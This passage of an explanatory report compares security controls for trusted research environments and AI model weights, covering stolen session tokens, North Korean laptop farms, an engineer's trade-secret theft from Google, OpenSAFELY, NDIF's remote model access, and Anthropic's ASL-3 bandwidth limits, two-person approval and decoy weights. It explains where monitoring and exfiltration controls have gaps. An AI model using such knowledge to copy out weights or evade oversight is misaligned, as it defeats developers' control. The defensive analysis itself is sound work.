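Many TREs use codes as the second factor. CBS texts them to researchers, and UK Biobank's platform uses an authenticator app. An attacker can steal a usable code through a fake login page, but not a usable response from a hardware key.

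In the 2025 revision of its *Digital Identity Guidelines*, the American standards institute NIST calls a login method phishing-resistant if it keeps a false site from obtaining anything usable on the real one, without relying on the user to notice the fraud. Hardware keys qualify, but codes that people type by hand do not, however they are delivered, because nothing ties the code to the site that asked for it.

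NIST defines three levels of assurance for logins. At the middle level, an organisation must offer users at least one phishing-resistant method. At the highest, every login must use one, with a secret key that nobody can copy off the device. NIST also restricts text messages and phone calls for logins, because criminals can take over a phone number. Organisations that use them must warn users of the risk and offer an alternative.

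| What the attacker has | Code by text message or app | Hardware key |
|---|---|---|
| The password only | Stops the login | Stops the login |
| A false login page | Does not stop it | Stops it |
| Help from the account holder | The holder can read out the code | The holder has to hand over the key or be present |
| A stolen session token | No protection | No protection |

The last row is the same for both methods because the attacker bypasses the login page. A hardware key proves that its holder was present when the session began. After that, the gateway relies on the token, and an ordinary token is not linked to the key used to obtain it. Replacing every text message with a hardware key would therefore have made a TRE much safer from phishing but would not have reduced its exposure to CitrixBleed.

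### Limiting what a stolen token can do

The simplest measure is to make tokens expire sooner. NIST recommends that sessions at the middle level end after 24 hours at most, or after an hour without activity. At the highest level it requires a new login after 12 hours, and recommends one after 15 minutes of inactivity. Short sessions help most once the leak has stopped, because stolen tokens soon expire. While the gateway is still leaking, an attacker can collect newer ones. An inactivity limit does little against an intruder who keeps the session active.

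Frequent logins also annoy researchers. One UK Biobank user complained about losing access while scripts ran. An operator can avoid much of this by letting calculations continue on the server after the session ends, as CASD does.

A stronger measure binds the token to a device. The researcher's computer holds a secret key in a security chip and must regularly prove to the gateway that it still has the key. A token copied from the gateway's memory is then useless on another machine, because the key was never in that memory. Google has developed a version of this for its Chrome browser, but the service the browser connects to must support it too. A gateway can get a similar result by requiring a certificate from a managed device on every connection. Neither method would help much if an intruder controlled the gateway, because the gateway checks the proof.

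An IP allowlist on a separate firewall in front of the gateway protects against undiscovered flaws. In both CitrixBleed campaigns the attacker had to reach the gateway to obtain a token, and normally again to use it. An allowlist would have blocked both steps for attackers outside the listed networks. The firewall has to be separate because a flawed gateway that applies its own list may process a hostile message before it rejects the sender. An attacker on a listed network can still reach the gateway, and the Turing's Tier 2 list covers a broad network.

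According to CBS's *Log in to Remote Access*, researchers first connect to a VPN and then log in to the desktop through a separate program. If the desktop gateway accepts connections only from the VPN, a token leaked from the gateway is useless to anyone outside the VPN. The VPN server faces the internet and can also have flaws, so this arrangement works best when the VPN and gateway come from different makers and don't share a login, because an attacker would then need to defeat both at the same time.

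The network can also allow the gateway to open only screen connections to desktops, while the file store accepts requests only from the desktops of the project concerned. An intruder who controls the gateway then still has to get into a desktop to reach any records. Someone who has hijacked a researcher's session is already at the desktop, so the store would need its own check to stop them, such as a touch of the hardware key before a project's files open. The researcher would have to do this once or twice a day. An intruder with only a stolen token could not open the files, but if the researcher had already opened them, the intruder could read them until they closed again.

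## Two American prosecutions involving managed company laptops

Requiring a managed laptop protects against a thief with a stolen session token, but not against a stranger operating the managed laptop or an authorised user who steals. American prosecutors have brought cases of both kinds. North Korean IT workers took jobs at hundreds of companies under stolen names and worked through company-issued laptops. A Google engineer, Linwei Ding, used his work laptop to take trade secrets about the company's AI data centres.

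### The laptops in Christina Chapman's house

Companies often post a laptop to a new remote worker's home. Christina Chapman received such laptops for workers who were really abroad, and kept the machines running in her Arizona house. Investigators call such a place a laptop farm. The Record's *Arizona woman sentenced to 8.5 years for running North Korean laptop farm* reports that she pleaded guilty to wire fraud, money laundering and identity theft in February 2025. A federal judge sentenced her that July.

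The house held more than 90 machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Woman Gets Eight Years for Part in $17m North Korean Scheme*, and Chapman kept notes of the company and false identity linked to each. She also shipped 49 laptops and other devices abroad, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border.

The workers used the identities of 68 real Americans to get jobs at 309 American businesses and two international ones, an average of between four and five employers per identity. The scheme brought in more than $17 million, or about $55,000 per company. That is roughly half a year's pay in the six-figure jobs the workers were seeking, which suggests that many employers noticed nothing for months. The radio station WYSU (2025) lists a car maker, an aerospace manufacturer and a Silicon Valley technology company among the employers.

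Chapman's fees were about 1% of the scheme's income. Fortune (2025) reports that the judge ordered her to forfeit $284,000 that was due to the North Koreans and to pay another $176,850, the amount she had charged them. An earlier article in Fortune (2025) reports that the people whose names the workers used acquired false tax liabilities, and that one could not get unemployment benefit because a worker was using the same Social Security number.

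Chapman's was one of many such farms. Nextgov's *US unveils multiple operations to shutter North Korean IT worker schemes* (2025) reports that the FBI raided 21 sites in 14 states between 10 and 17 June 2025 and seized about 137 laptops. The Justice Department gives larger totals of 29 suspected farms in 16 states and about 200 computers, probably because it includes earlier searches. It also announced two indictments, a plea agreement, an arrest and the seizure of 29 financial accounts. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the workers in these cases had found jobs at more than 100 American companies. In November 2025 the department announced four more guilty pleas and more than $15 million in forfeitures, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Announces Major Enforcement Actions Targeting North Korean Remote IT Worker Schemes* (2025).

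### Why the device, the address and the login looked correct

The laptops in Chapman's house could pass a device check because they were the employers' own machines. The workers operated them remotely from abroad, so each command reached the employers' systems from the laptop, as though someone were sitting at it.

The network address was also genuine and belonged to a household in the United States, so a rule that blocked foreign addresses would have allowed the connection. An employer's VPN would also have accepted it, because it came from an approved laptop. The devices that Chapman shipped abroad were easier to catch by network address, since their users would have had to disguise a foreign one.

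These workers did not need to steal passwords, because their employers had given them accounts. MFA does not stop an impostor who registers the phone or key on the first day of the job. According to the hospitals, outsiders at UK Biobank used the logins of researchers whose identities were real. In the laptop cases, the identities were already false when the employers created the accounts, so better login technology could not correct the problem.

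A background check has a similar limit. Each stolen identity belonged to a real person, so a search under that name could return a genuine Social Security number and a clean history. The employer would still not know whether the applicant was that person.

Ninety laptops on one home internet connection would look suspicious, but they belonged to many companies, and each company saw only its own. A TRE that serves researchers from hundreds of institutions could more easily notice a similar pattern, such as people from six universities all connecting from one house. It would not see this pattern if researchers connected through their employers' VPNs, as they do at ONS.

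### Keeping a false researcher out of a TRE

The British rules for working at home would not have stopped this scheme by themselves. A laptop running in a helper's house can satisfy ONS's rules on the device, the VPN and the home address, and ONS relies on the employer to know its staff. If a university had hired an impostor entirely by video call, its assurance about that person would be no more reliable than one from the companies Chapman deceived.

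Meeting the researcher in person is a much stronger check. CASD does this when it takes fingerprints, and its sealed terminal rules out remote control. A helper could perhaps enrol in a worker's place with a forged document, but would then have to put a finger on the reader at every login. One person could do that for a single false researcher, but staff would recognise someone who enrolled as 68 of them. Work in a supervised Safe Room has the same advantage if staff compare the visitor with a reliable identity document.

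The workers also tried to get jobs at two government agencies, Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the Federal Protective Service, but failed, according to WYSU. Stricter vetting may be the reason, though public accounts of the case don't establish it. However, a senior FBI official told reporters that at least one government contractor had hired such a worker.

Pixel-only streaming would have limited what someone posing as a researcher could take, though it would not have kept them out. That limit matters because the FBI has warned, according to Crowell & Moring, that some of the North Korean workers also steal confidential information and use it for extortion.

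### What Google's controls recorded

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres, a job that required confidential documents. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes how Google protected them. Every device had to authenticate before joining the corporate network, and every employee used two-factor login. Google restricted the most sensitive material to staff whose duties related to it. The company also logged file transfers to outside storage services and ran a data loss prevention system, which monitors information leaving a network. Another system raised an alarm if an employee's account connected from one place while their badge opened a door in another.

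Prosecutors had a reason to present these measures favourably, because American law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Even so, many TREs could not list as many measures for the device and the login. Ding met all these conditions legitimately, since he was an approved employee using his own account and company laptop.

Between May 2022 and May 2023 he copied material from confidential files into new documents on the laptop and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. There were more than 1,000 files, twice the number in the Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024). According to both indictments, his method helped him avoid immediate detection. Google's monitoring was presumably better at detecting its own files than their contents in another form. UK Biobank's download block has a similar gap.

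Google noticed only when Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account on 2 December 2023, while he was in China. The company automatically restricted the network access of employees travelling there. It is unclear how he got round this, but he was hiding the trip. A colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building on three days that month to make it look as if he was at work. A badge record shows only where the badge was, just as a device check shows only which laptop is connected.

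On 8 December a Google investigator questioned Ding, who said that he wanted evidence of his own work. He signed a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier uploads, and Google left his access in place for another three weeks. Evidence at his trial showed that he downloaded the stolen documents to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He resigned on 26 December, so he must have downloaded them after signing the statement.

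Around 29 December, Google learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. It then suspended his access, locked the laptop remotely and searched his network history, where it found the uploads of 2022 and 2023, the first made more than 19 months earlier. The evidence was already in Google's logs, but until December nobody had a strong enough reason to look for it. Locking the laptop could not recover what Ding had already uploaded to his own account.

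### What Ding took, and his sentence

The superseding indictment divides the material into seven categories, none of which is model weights. The categories cover the design of Google's own AI chips, the machines built around those chips and around chips bought from another company, the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and a custom network card.

The trial evidence came to more than 2,000 pages, which is only a few megabytes of text. Model weights can be tens of thousands of times larger, so Google's failure to notice Ding's uploads is weak evidence that it would miss a theft of weights. The documents were still valuable, and Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

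In January 2026 a jury deliberated for three hours and convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The espionage counts required proof that he knew or intended the theft would benefit the Chinese government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions on 20 August for insufficient evidence. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government.

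The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Miller also reports a fine of $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement and argued that Google suffered no actual loss, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the secrets to anyone.

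Ding is appealing. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The sanctions list includes five Chinese entities (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That description helped Ding in court, but it also suggests that the monitoring was weak. A disorganised thief went unnoticed for 19 months at one of the world's largest technology companies, so a trained one could expect to do at least as well.

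### Matching the control to the failure

The North Korean workers exploited their employers' failure to establish who was using the laptops. In Ding's case, Google knew who the user was, but his laptop could store readable copies of confidential documents and send them to an outside account. The controls for these two problems hardly overlap.

| Control | North Korean workers | Ding |
|---|---|---|
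| Managed device | No protection: the laptop was the employer's | No protection: the laptop was his own work machine |
| Restriction to approved networks | Little protection: the laptop was in an American home | Little protection: he was entitled to use Google's network |
| MFA | No protection: the impostor was the registered user | No protection |
| Identity check in person, with a fingerprint at each login | Would have stopped nearly all of them | No protection |
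| Pixel-only streaming | Limits theft to what the screen shows | Would have kept the documents off the laptop |
| No internet access from the remote desktop | Blocks uploads from inside | Blocks uploads from inside |
| Output check | Can catch stolen files | Can catch stolen files |

Device checks are still worth having because they keep out infected home computers and strangers who have only a password. But they don't stop someone the company was wrong to hire or trust, because the company gives that person an approved device.

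Stopping Ding would have required all three controls at the bottom of the table: pixel-only streaming, no internet access and an output check. He could still have copied the text into new documents inside the environment, but they could have left only through the output check. A reviewer who opened a file of chip specifications addressed to a personal account would have had clear grounds to reject it.

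Google would have found it hard to run its engineering this way. Ding's uploads averaged about 20 files a week, and thousands of engineers legitimately move far more than that every day. They need the internet and outside software, and they produce files for other people to use. A TRE can hold results for a day or two because a researcher exports only a few tables at the end of an analysis. A technology company could apply the same rules to a limited set of documents, such as chip designs, and leave the rest of its work on ordinary laptops. Some engineers would then have to work in two places and would be tempted to carry notes between them.

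Even a complete set of TRE controls would not have stopped Ding from photographing the screen. If one photograph captured one page, he could have copied all 2,000 pages in a year by taking about six a day. Other engineers allegedly did something similar. In February 2026 prosecutors charged Samaneh Ghandali, her husband and her sister with stealing trade secrets from Google and other companies, according to the Justice Department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

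According to the charges, Ghandali sent hundreds of Google's files to an outside messaging platform until Google's security systems detected the transfers and the company cut off her access in August 2023. Like Ding, she then signed a false statement about what she had done. Over the following months, she and her husband allegedly photographed hundreds of screens of confidential information. The night before they flew to Iran, she took about 24 photographs of her husband's work computer, which belonged to another company.

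If this account is right, they switched to the camera because another route had been detected. An employee who opens 2,000 pages unrelated to their current work may stand out in a server's log. But Ding's job entitled him to read the documents he stole, so a log of what he opened would have looked much like that of an engineer doing the work.

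## OpenSAFELY and the National Deep Inference Fabric: running code without opening the data

Ding could steal documents because his job required him to open them, and a remote desktop likewise lets researchers open confidential records. OpenSAFELY, a British TRE for medical records, removes this access. Researchers write their analysis using made-up data, send the finished code to run on the real records, and see only tables and graphs of the results. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an American research service, similarly runs researchers' experiments on AI models it hosts and returns the internal values they ask for.

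### From dummy data to a released table

OpenSAFELY mainly uses patient records kept by general practitioners (GPs), Britain's family doctors. Its software runs inside the data centres of TPP and Optum (formerly EMIS), the two largest suppliers of electronic records to the National Health Service (NHS), so the records stay where they are. The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford leads the software's development, while NHS England controls the data and approves projects.

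A researcher first uses ehrQL, a query language for health records, to specify the patients and facts a study needs. OpenSAFELY's tools then generate dummy data, random records with the same structure as the real ones. The researcher uses this data to write and test the statistical analysis in Python, R or Stata. Anyone can do this much without permission, because it uses no real patient records.

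Once NHS England has approved the project, the researcher logs in to a website and chooses which parts of the code to run. The system sends the code into the data centre, where it runs automatically on the patients' records. The researcher then reviews the output in Airlock, a viewing tool inside the secure environment, according to OpenSAFELY's documentation. Airlock shows tables, graphs and log files for diagnosing errors, and it restricts very large files and certain file types.

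To take results out, the researcher checks them for anything that could identify a person, then fills in a form explaining each file. Two trained output checkers, who cannot see the patient records either, separately mark each file as approved, approved subject to a change, or rejected. The files leave only when both approve. Most requests take less than seven days, according to OpenSAFELY's description of the service.

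Researchers therefore see their results before anyone has checked them. An unchecked table might contain a count of one or two patients, and a researcher could photograph it. But the researcher would capture only a summary and could not scroll through the records behind it. The same limit would apply to a colleague with a borrowed login or an intruder with a stolen session token.

### Scale and the public log

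*Unlocking the value of health data in the midst of a pandemic*, an undated article from NIHR ARC Oxford and Thames Valley, reported that OpenSAFELY covered about 58 million people and had 84 projects. The project count is probably old. OpenSAFELY began under legal directions that limited it to COVID-19, but a pilot scheme has allowed research on any health topic since 2025. Even so, 84 projects is only about a tenth of the ONS service's total, so OpenSAFELY's methods are still untested with a much larger and more varied group of researchers.

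The 58 million included patients from both companies' databases. According to the Bennett Institute (2025), a researcher writes the data preparation code once, OpenSAFELY's tools translate it for each database, and the researcher combines the two sets of results. In January 2026, however, Optum's data were closed to researchers until the company and NHS England agreed on funding. Leaving records with the companies that already hold them avoids making another copy, but makes research depend on those companies' continued cooperation.

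For every run of code on patients' records, a public website shows who requested it, when, and who released the results. Researchers may keep code private while they develop an analysis, but they must publish it with the results, or within 12 months of running it on real data if the project is unfinished.

This log is much more informative than a remote desktop's, which shows what a researcher opened but not why, because OpenSAFELY keeps the program the researcher ran. A script that searched for one particular person would stay on record under the researcher's name, and the researcher would struggle to explain it.

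However, the log discourages misuse only if someone might read the code. The journal article *OpenSAFELY* explains that the system enforces code sharing and the public log but only encourages code review. Automated tests check that a script will run, not that its purpose is legitimate. OpenSAFELY therefore relies on its output checkers to stop a harmful result from leaving, and on the log to help trace whoever asked for it.

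Researchers write the code without seeing patients' records, so the developers can publish it. The developers' claim to be certain that the code discloses nothing about patients is slightly too strong, because a researcher who has seen an unreleased result in Airlock could mention it in the next version of a script. This risk is small compared with that of accidentally publishing a data file, as some UK Biobank researchers did.

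### The case against viewing records

OpenSAFELY's designers argue that removing names and addresses from detailed medical records does little to protect patients. Someone who knows a few public facts about a celebrity, such as the dates of an operation or a birth, could search for a matching record and read the rest of it. The designers therefore treat such records as though they still identified people. They think a research environment should do its best to ensure that nobody needs to look at the raw data.

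*A comprehensive high cost drugs dataset from the NHS in England*, a report on data available through the platform, applies this reasoning to remote desktops as well as downloads, because both let researchers view large volumes of records. A TRE can detect misuse from its logs, as Ritchie and Smith would reply, but only after the researcher has read the record. A statistician counting how many patients had a heart attack after a certain treatment does not need to read any records.

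The argument has persuaded some critics of earlier plans to analyse GP records nationally. The British Medical Association, the Royal College of GPs and medConfidential had all objected to those plans, but they wrote to the health secretary in support of OpenSAFELY. MedConfidential also criticised UK Biobank for letting results out unchecked.

### What researchers give up

Debugging is slower in OpenSAFELY than at a remote desktop. Suppose an analysis fails because one patient's recorded date of death is earlier than their date of birth. At a remote desktop, the researcher can find the row and decide what to do about it. In OpenSAFELY, the random dummy data may not contain that mistake, so the code can pass every test and still fail on the real records. The researcher then has to work out the cause from a log file, change the code and submit another job. A mistake that produces a plausible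 but wrong answer is worse, because no error message appears.

Researchers are also limited to the tables and columns that OpenSAFELY has prepared. This standard structure lets teams reuse each other's code and run the same code at both companies, but it leaves less room for unusual questions. For example, according to the drugs report, its data include no free text, so nobody could use them to study how doctors describe symptoms in their notes.

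OpenSAFELY hinders exploratory work most, because some research begins when a person browses the data and notices something odd. Its users can ask for as many summaries as they like, but they have to think of each one in advance. The designers' argument is therefore more convincing for studies that start with a clear question than for exploratory ones.

The Bennett Institute concedes that there are "a few hoops to jump through". New users have to learn ehrQL and often Git, a tool for tracking changes to code, so OpenSAFELY pairs them with experienced researchers who give intensive help at first. Outputs still have to be checked when code runs remotely, and the cost of staffing such checks had deterred UK Biobank. OpenSAFELY's checks tend to take longer than CASD's, but researchers can study their results in Airlock while they wait.

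### Why NDIF exists

Researchers who study how AI models work have a different reason to run code on someone else's computers, which is that the largest models are too big for their own. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model with 530 billion weights, which needs a terabyte of memory on specialised chips just to run. They examined 184 papers on the internal workings of models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing scores about 25%. Much better models were available to download, but many university groups lacked the hardware or engineering skills to run them.

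NDIF addresses this by keeping large models loaded on shared computers. A team at Northeastern University in Boston develops it with money from the US National Science Foundation, and the University of Illinois supplies the computing. Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, a free Python package from the same team.

Unlike the text-only interfaces of commercial AI services, NNsight lets researchers read a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates while processing a prompt. Researchers can also change these numbers and observe how the answer changes, or obtain gradients, which measure how strongly each internal number affects a result.

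### One request, step by step

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues illustrate the method with an experiment on a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The experiment changes three neurons, which are individual positions in the model's internal calculations.

1. The researcher names the model. NNsight downloads an outline of it from Hugging Face, a website that distributes AI models. The outline gives the model's layers and their sizes but contains no weights.
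2. The researcher writes the prompt "The truth is the", an instruction to set the three neurons to the value 10, and a command to save the model's output.
3. Nothing runs yet. NNsight turns the instructions into an "intervention graph", which lists the operations and where each one connects to the model's own calculation, and sends it to NDIF.
4. NDIF passes the graph to the machines that hold the model. If a model is too big for one machine, each holds a slice of the weights and receives the whole graph.
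5. The model processes the prompt. When the calculation reaches the three neurons, the server replaces their values with the researcher's and continues.
6. NDIF collects the saved output and notifies the researcher's computer, which downloads it.

The output gives a score to each possible next word. With the three neurons changed, the highest-scoring word is "lie" instead of "truth". The researcher has altered the model's calculation without having a copy of its weights.

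The exchange with the server adds a roughly constant delay. In the paper's tests, running an experiment remotely was faster than running it on the team's own high-performance computer for models with about 3 billion weights or more. NDIF also saves the time needed to load a model, which grows with the model's size.

### A service for open models

In April 2026, NDIF's *Get Started* listed several Llama 3.1 models and versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as free and "open for public use". NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also displayed OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and an image generator, and users could request other models. The largest model displayed was Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion weights. According to *The Fabric*, NDIF reserves its publicly funded computers for researchers and educators who have an American affiliation or collaborator. The team is still developing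 the software and released NNsight version 0.8.4 in November 2026.

Anyone can download the weights of the models NDIF hosts, so a thief would gain nothing by taking them from its servers. Its developers built it to share computing power. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call its lack of closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude a key limitation. They argue that companies could adopt the same method while keeping their weights secret, but their tests measured speed. Nobody appears to have shown that NDIF would protect secret weights from a user determined to extract them.

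The paper says that NDIF users work with a copy of the weights and cannot change the originals. This stops people who share the same loaded model from spoiling each other's experiments, but it would not keep the weights secret, because a copy is as valuable to a thief as the original. NDIF's project page lists access to a model's weights as a feature of NNsight. That is useful for research on an open model, but a developer with a private model would have to remove or restrict it.

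NDIF also restricts the form of a request. Users send an intervention graph, which gives the server a defined list of operations rather than arbitrary code. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compare this with Garçon, an internal system at the AI company Anthropic that lets researchers run any code on a model. They consider it unsafe for several people to share a model under those conditions, so each Garçon user needs a separate copy, which is expensive.

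NNsight has changed since that paper, and its users now write "ordinary Python" inside an experiment. In January 2026, NDIF added a section to its documentation on a "whitelist" of Python modules for remote jobs, which suggests the service limits what submitted code can use. The 2024 paper's account of safe sharing may therefore not describe the current software exactly.

### Permission, inspection and the size of the answer

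| | OpenSAFELY | NDIF |
|---|---|---|
| Who can send requests | Researchers on projects that NHS England has approved | Registered users, subject to the model provider's permission |
| What they can ask for | Analyses of prepared tables that fit the approved project | Almost any experiment on a hosted model's internal values |
| Who inspects the request | Software tests whether the code will run; human review is optional | Software |
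| Who inspects the results | Two trained people | No output check |
| What comes back | Approved summaries, with limits on file size and type | The values that the researcher chose to save |

Both systems run the researcher's code where the data is held, but much of OpenSAFELY's protection comes from limiting what it returns. If it returned every file a script produced, a researcher could send a short program and receive the patients' records. NDIF returns whatever its users choose to save, which is reasonable for models that anyone can download. In an NDIF proposal, the team says researchers can experiment on large models "without taking custody of the underlying model". For a private model, whether that held would depend on which values the service returned.

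NDIF's legitimate results can also be far larger than a table of averages. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and each produces 16,384 numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). Saving every layer's output for one token produces about two million numbers, or 4 megabytes at two bytes each. A thousand-token document produces about 4 gigabytes. An OpenSAFELY checker can read a table and notice that one cell describes a single patient. Nobody could review millions of activations that way, so checking NDIF's outputs would have to rely largely on software and on limits set before the experiment runs.

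## How AI developers restrict the movement of model weights

Unlike an experiment on NDIF's open models, a remote session on a private model would run inside an environment that the developer already guards against theft. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described its protections in unusual detail in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of requirements from Anthropic's voluntary safety policy. The company adopted them in May 2025 with its model Claude Opus 4, before it had decided whether the model needed them. Its main worry was that someone with a basic scientific education might use a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic filters its own service to block the most dangerous help, but a thief could run stolen weights on other computers without the filters. The company therefore combined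 the filters with more than 100 new security controls.

Nearly all public information about these controls comes from Anthropic. Outside auditors have certified its general security management under standards such as ISO 27001, for which CASD is also certified. Anthropic reports that outside experts found ways to improve its early ASL-3 design, but it has not published their findings.

### Limits on outbound bandwidth

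Most of the new controls follow the practice of other security-conscious companies. Another limits how fast data can leave the environments that hold the weights, and Anthropic considers it more experimental.

A cap on bytes per hour works without identifying which information is confidential, unlike the monitoring that Linwei Ding evaded at Google. A thief can rename a file of weights, encrypt it or split it up, but must still transfer roughly the same number of bytes. Storing each weight less precisely shrinks the file and makes the model somewhat worse, but the file is still very large. At one gigabyte an hour, copying out a 140-gigabyte model would take almost six days, which gives the developer time to notice and cut the connection.

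The same cap would give a TRE little protection, because a table of diagnoses can be tiny and leaking even a small part of it can harm the people it describes. By contrast, part of a model's weights is usually of little use without the rest.

A low cap is practical because a language model normally answers in text, which takes up very little space. At about six bytes a word, a 140-gigabyte model is equivalent to 23 billion words, far more than one researcher would receive by asking questions. A popular service could exceed that, since a billion answers of 300 words each come to about 1.8 terabytes, enough for a dozen copies of the model. A single cap on the whole service would therefore be high enough for a thief to copy the model without reaching it. The developer needs separate limits for different parts of the system, and has to look for unusual traffic within them. Anthropic's security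 systems block suspicious traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use, but the company does not disclose the limits or where they apply.

In 2025 Anthropic called the controls "preliminary". Its goal, which it expected to reach over time, was to make the limits low enough that stealing weights unnoticed would be very difficult, even for someone who had already broken into much of its network. Setting the limits had already been useful, because staff had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems and why.

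Anthropic also thought it might eventually have to keep weights on airgapped networks, which have no connection to outside networks. This would rule out an ordinary remote desktop, which needs a connection to send the picture of the screen. A researcher would have to travel to the machine, as users of the first safe rooms did.

A cap on traffic leaving a data centre protects only the copies of the weights inside it. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, though the speaker expected this to become less common.

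OpenAI described a different limit in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024). Its research environment could send traffic only to an approved list of internet destinations. The two methods work well together because the list stops a thief from sending even a small file to an unlisted server, but does not limit how much can go to a listed one.

### Approval by two people

An Anthropic employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time. The permission expires automatically after a limited period. OpenAI said in 2024 that it also required more than one person to approve access to the storage that holds its research models' weights.

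This is stricter than entry to most TREs, where an approved researcher can open the data at any time until the project ends. A criminal who took over an Anthropic employee's account would still have to persuade a colleague to approve a request. Because permissions are temporary, fewer people have access at any moment, and the security team has less activity to watch. However, the approval does not stop an intruder who hijacks a session after it has been granted.

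OpenSAFELY's two checkers examine results before they are released, whereas the second person at Anthropic considers an employee's reason for wanting access. That person cannot tell from the reason what the employee will do with the access, and may approve routine requests without much thought when busy. An employee whose job required access, as Ding's did at Google, would probably have a convincing reason.

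The programs that run a model have to read its weights, so someone who can alter those programs might copy the weights without requesting permission. Anthropic therefore requires additional reviews of some changes to the code repositories that hold weights and security infrastructure. Programmers must also sign their changes cryptographically, which proves whose key approved them. Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.

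Anthropic's plans from October 2024, which it still publishes alongside its policy history (Anthropic, 2026), included research tools that work without direct access to the weights, an approach similar to NDIF's. The plans also included fake model weights as bait. Employees have no legitimate reason to open these files, so any access to them signals wrongdoing.

Anthropic manages its staff's laptops and allows only approved programs to run on them. It expects these controls and its monitoring software to block less sophisticated malware. Companies that host Claude in their own systems must apply equivalent controls, including MFA, access logs and protections against insiders. The weights' security therefore depends partly on these companies, much as a British TRE's security depends on universities.

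Anthropic's list of further work in 2025 began with "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses", so some people or systems were evidently not yet subject to all the controls. The company did not say how many.

### Which attackers the measures were meant to stop

ASL-3 requires Anthropic to be highly protected against most attackers, including hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and some of its own employees. It also covers state-sponsored hackers if they use broad methods against many targets at once.

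It excludes states that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten other groups with comparable resources that can develop new attacks from undiscovered software flaws. The company reasoned that the model would not make these groups much more dangerous, because they could already do serious harm without it. This argument is plausible for weapons, since a state has its own scientists, but weaker for other uses of a stolen model, such as catching up with a commercial rival.

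The exclusion of insiders matters more for a remote session. Anthropic defines a "basic" insider as one with no access to the systems that process model weights, and a "sophisticated" insider as one who has standing access or can request it for a limited time. ASL-3 covers only basic insiders. An outside researcher with a temporary session on a system that processes weights would resemble a sophisticated insider, whom the standard excludes, even if the researcher knew little about hacking.

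Until 14 May 2025, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic widened the exclusion in the same month that it announced it had met the standard. Two-person approval still makes theft harder for employees with access, but Anthropic did not claim to be highly protected against them.

### RAND's five security levels

Developers often describe their security using a scale from RAND, an American research institute. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined the scale's five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop. They also identified 38 distinct attack methods and estimated how feasible each would be for different attackers, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive was one of the researchers.

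| Security level | Attackers it should probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers |
| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 are separate standards, despite the similar names. Anthropic's list of attackers looks much like the one for SL3, but it leaves out insiders who can access the weights.

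Work since 2024 has concentrated on SL5, the highest level of the scale. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn that level into requirements for data centres. It aims for rules that operators can update and that interfere as little as possible with productive work. In an essay for IFP, an American think tank, researchers who worked on the RAND report proposed a national effort to reach SL5 and warned that AI models would increasingly help attackers who have fewer resources. This makes the scale harder to apply, because a small criminal group with capable AI agents may be able to carry out attacks that once needed a larger organisation. Security that was adequate against such a group in 2025 may therefore no longer be enough.

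### What developers promise in 2026

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

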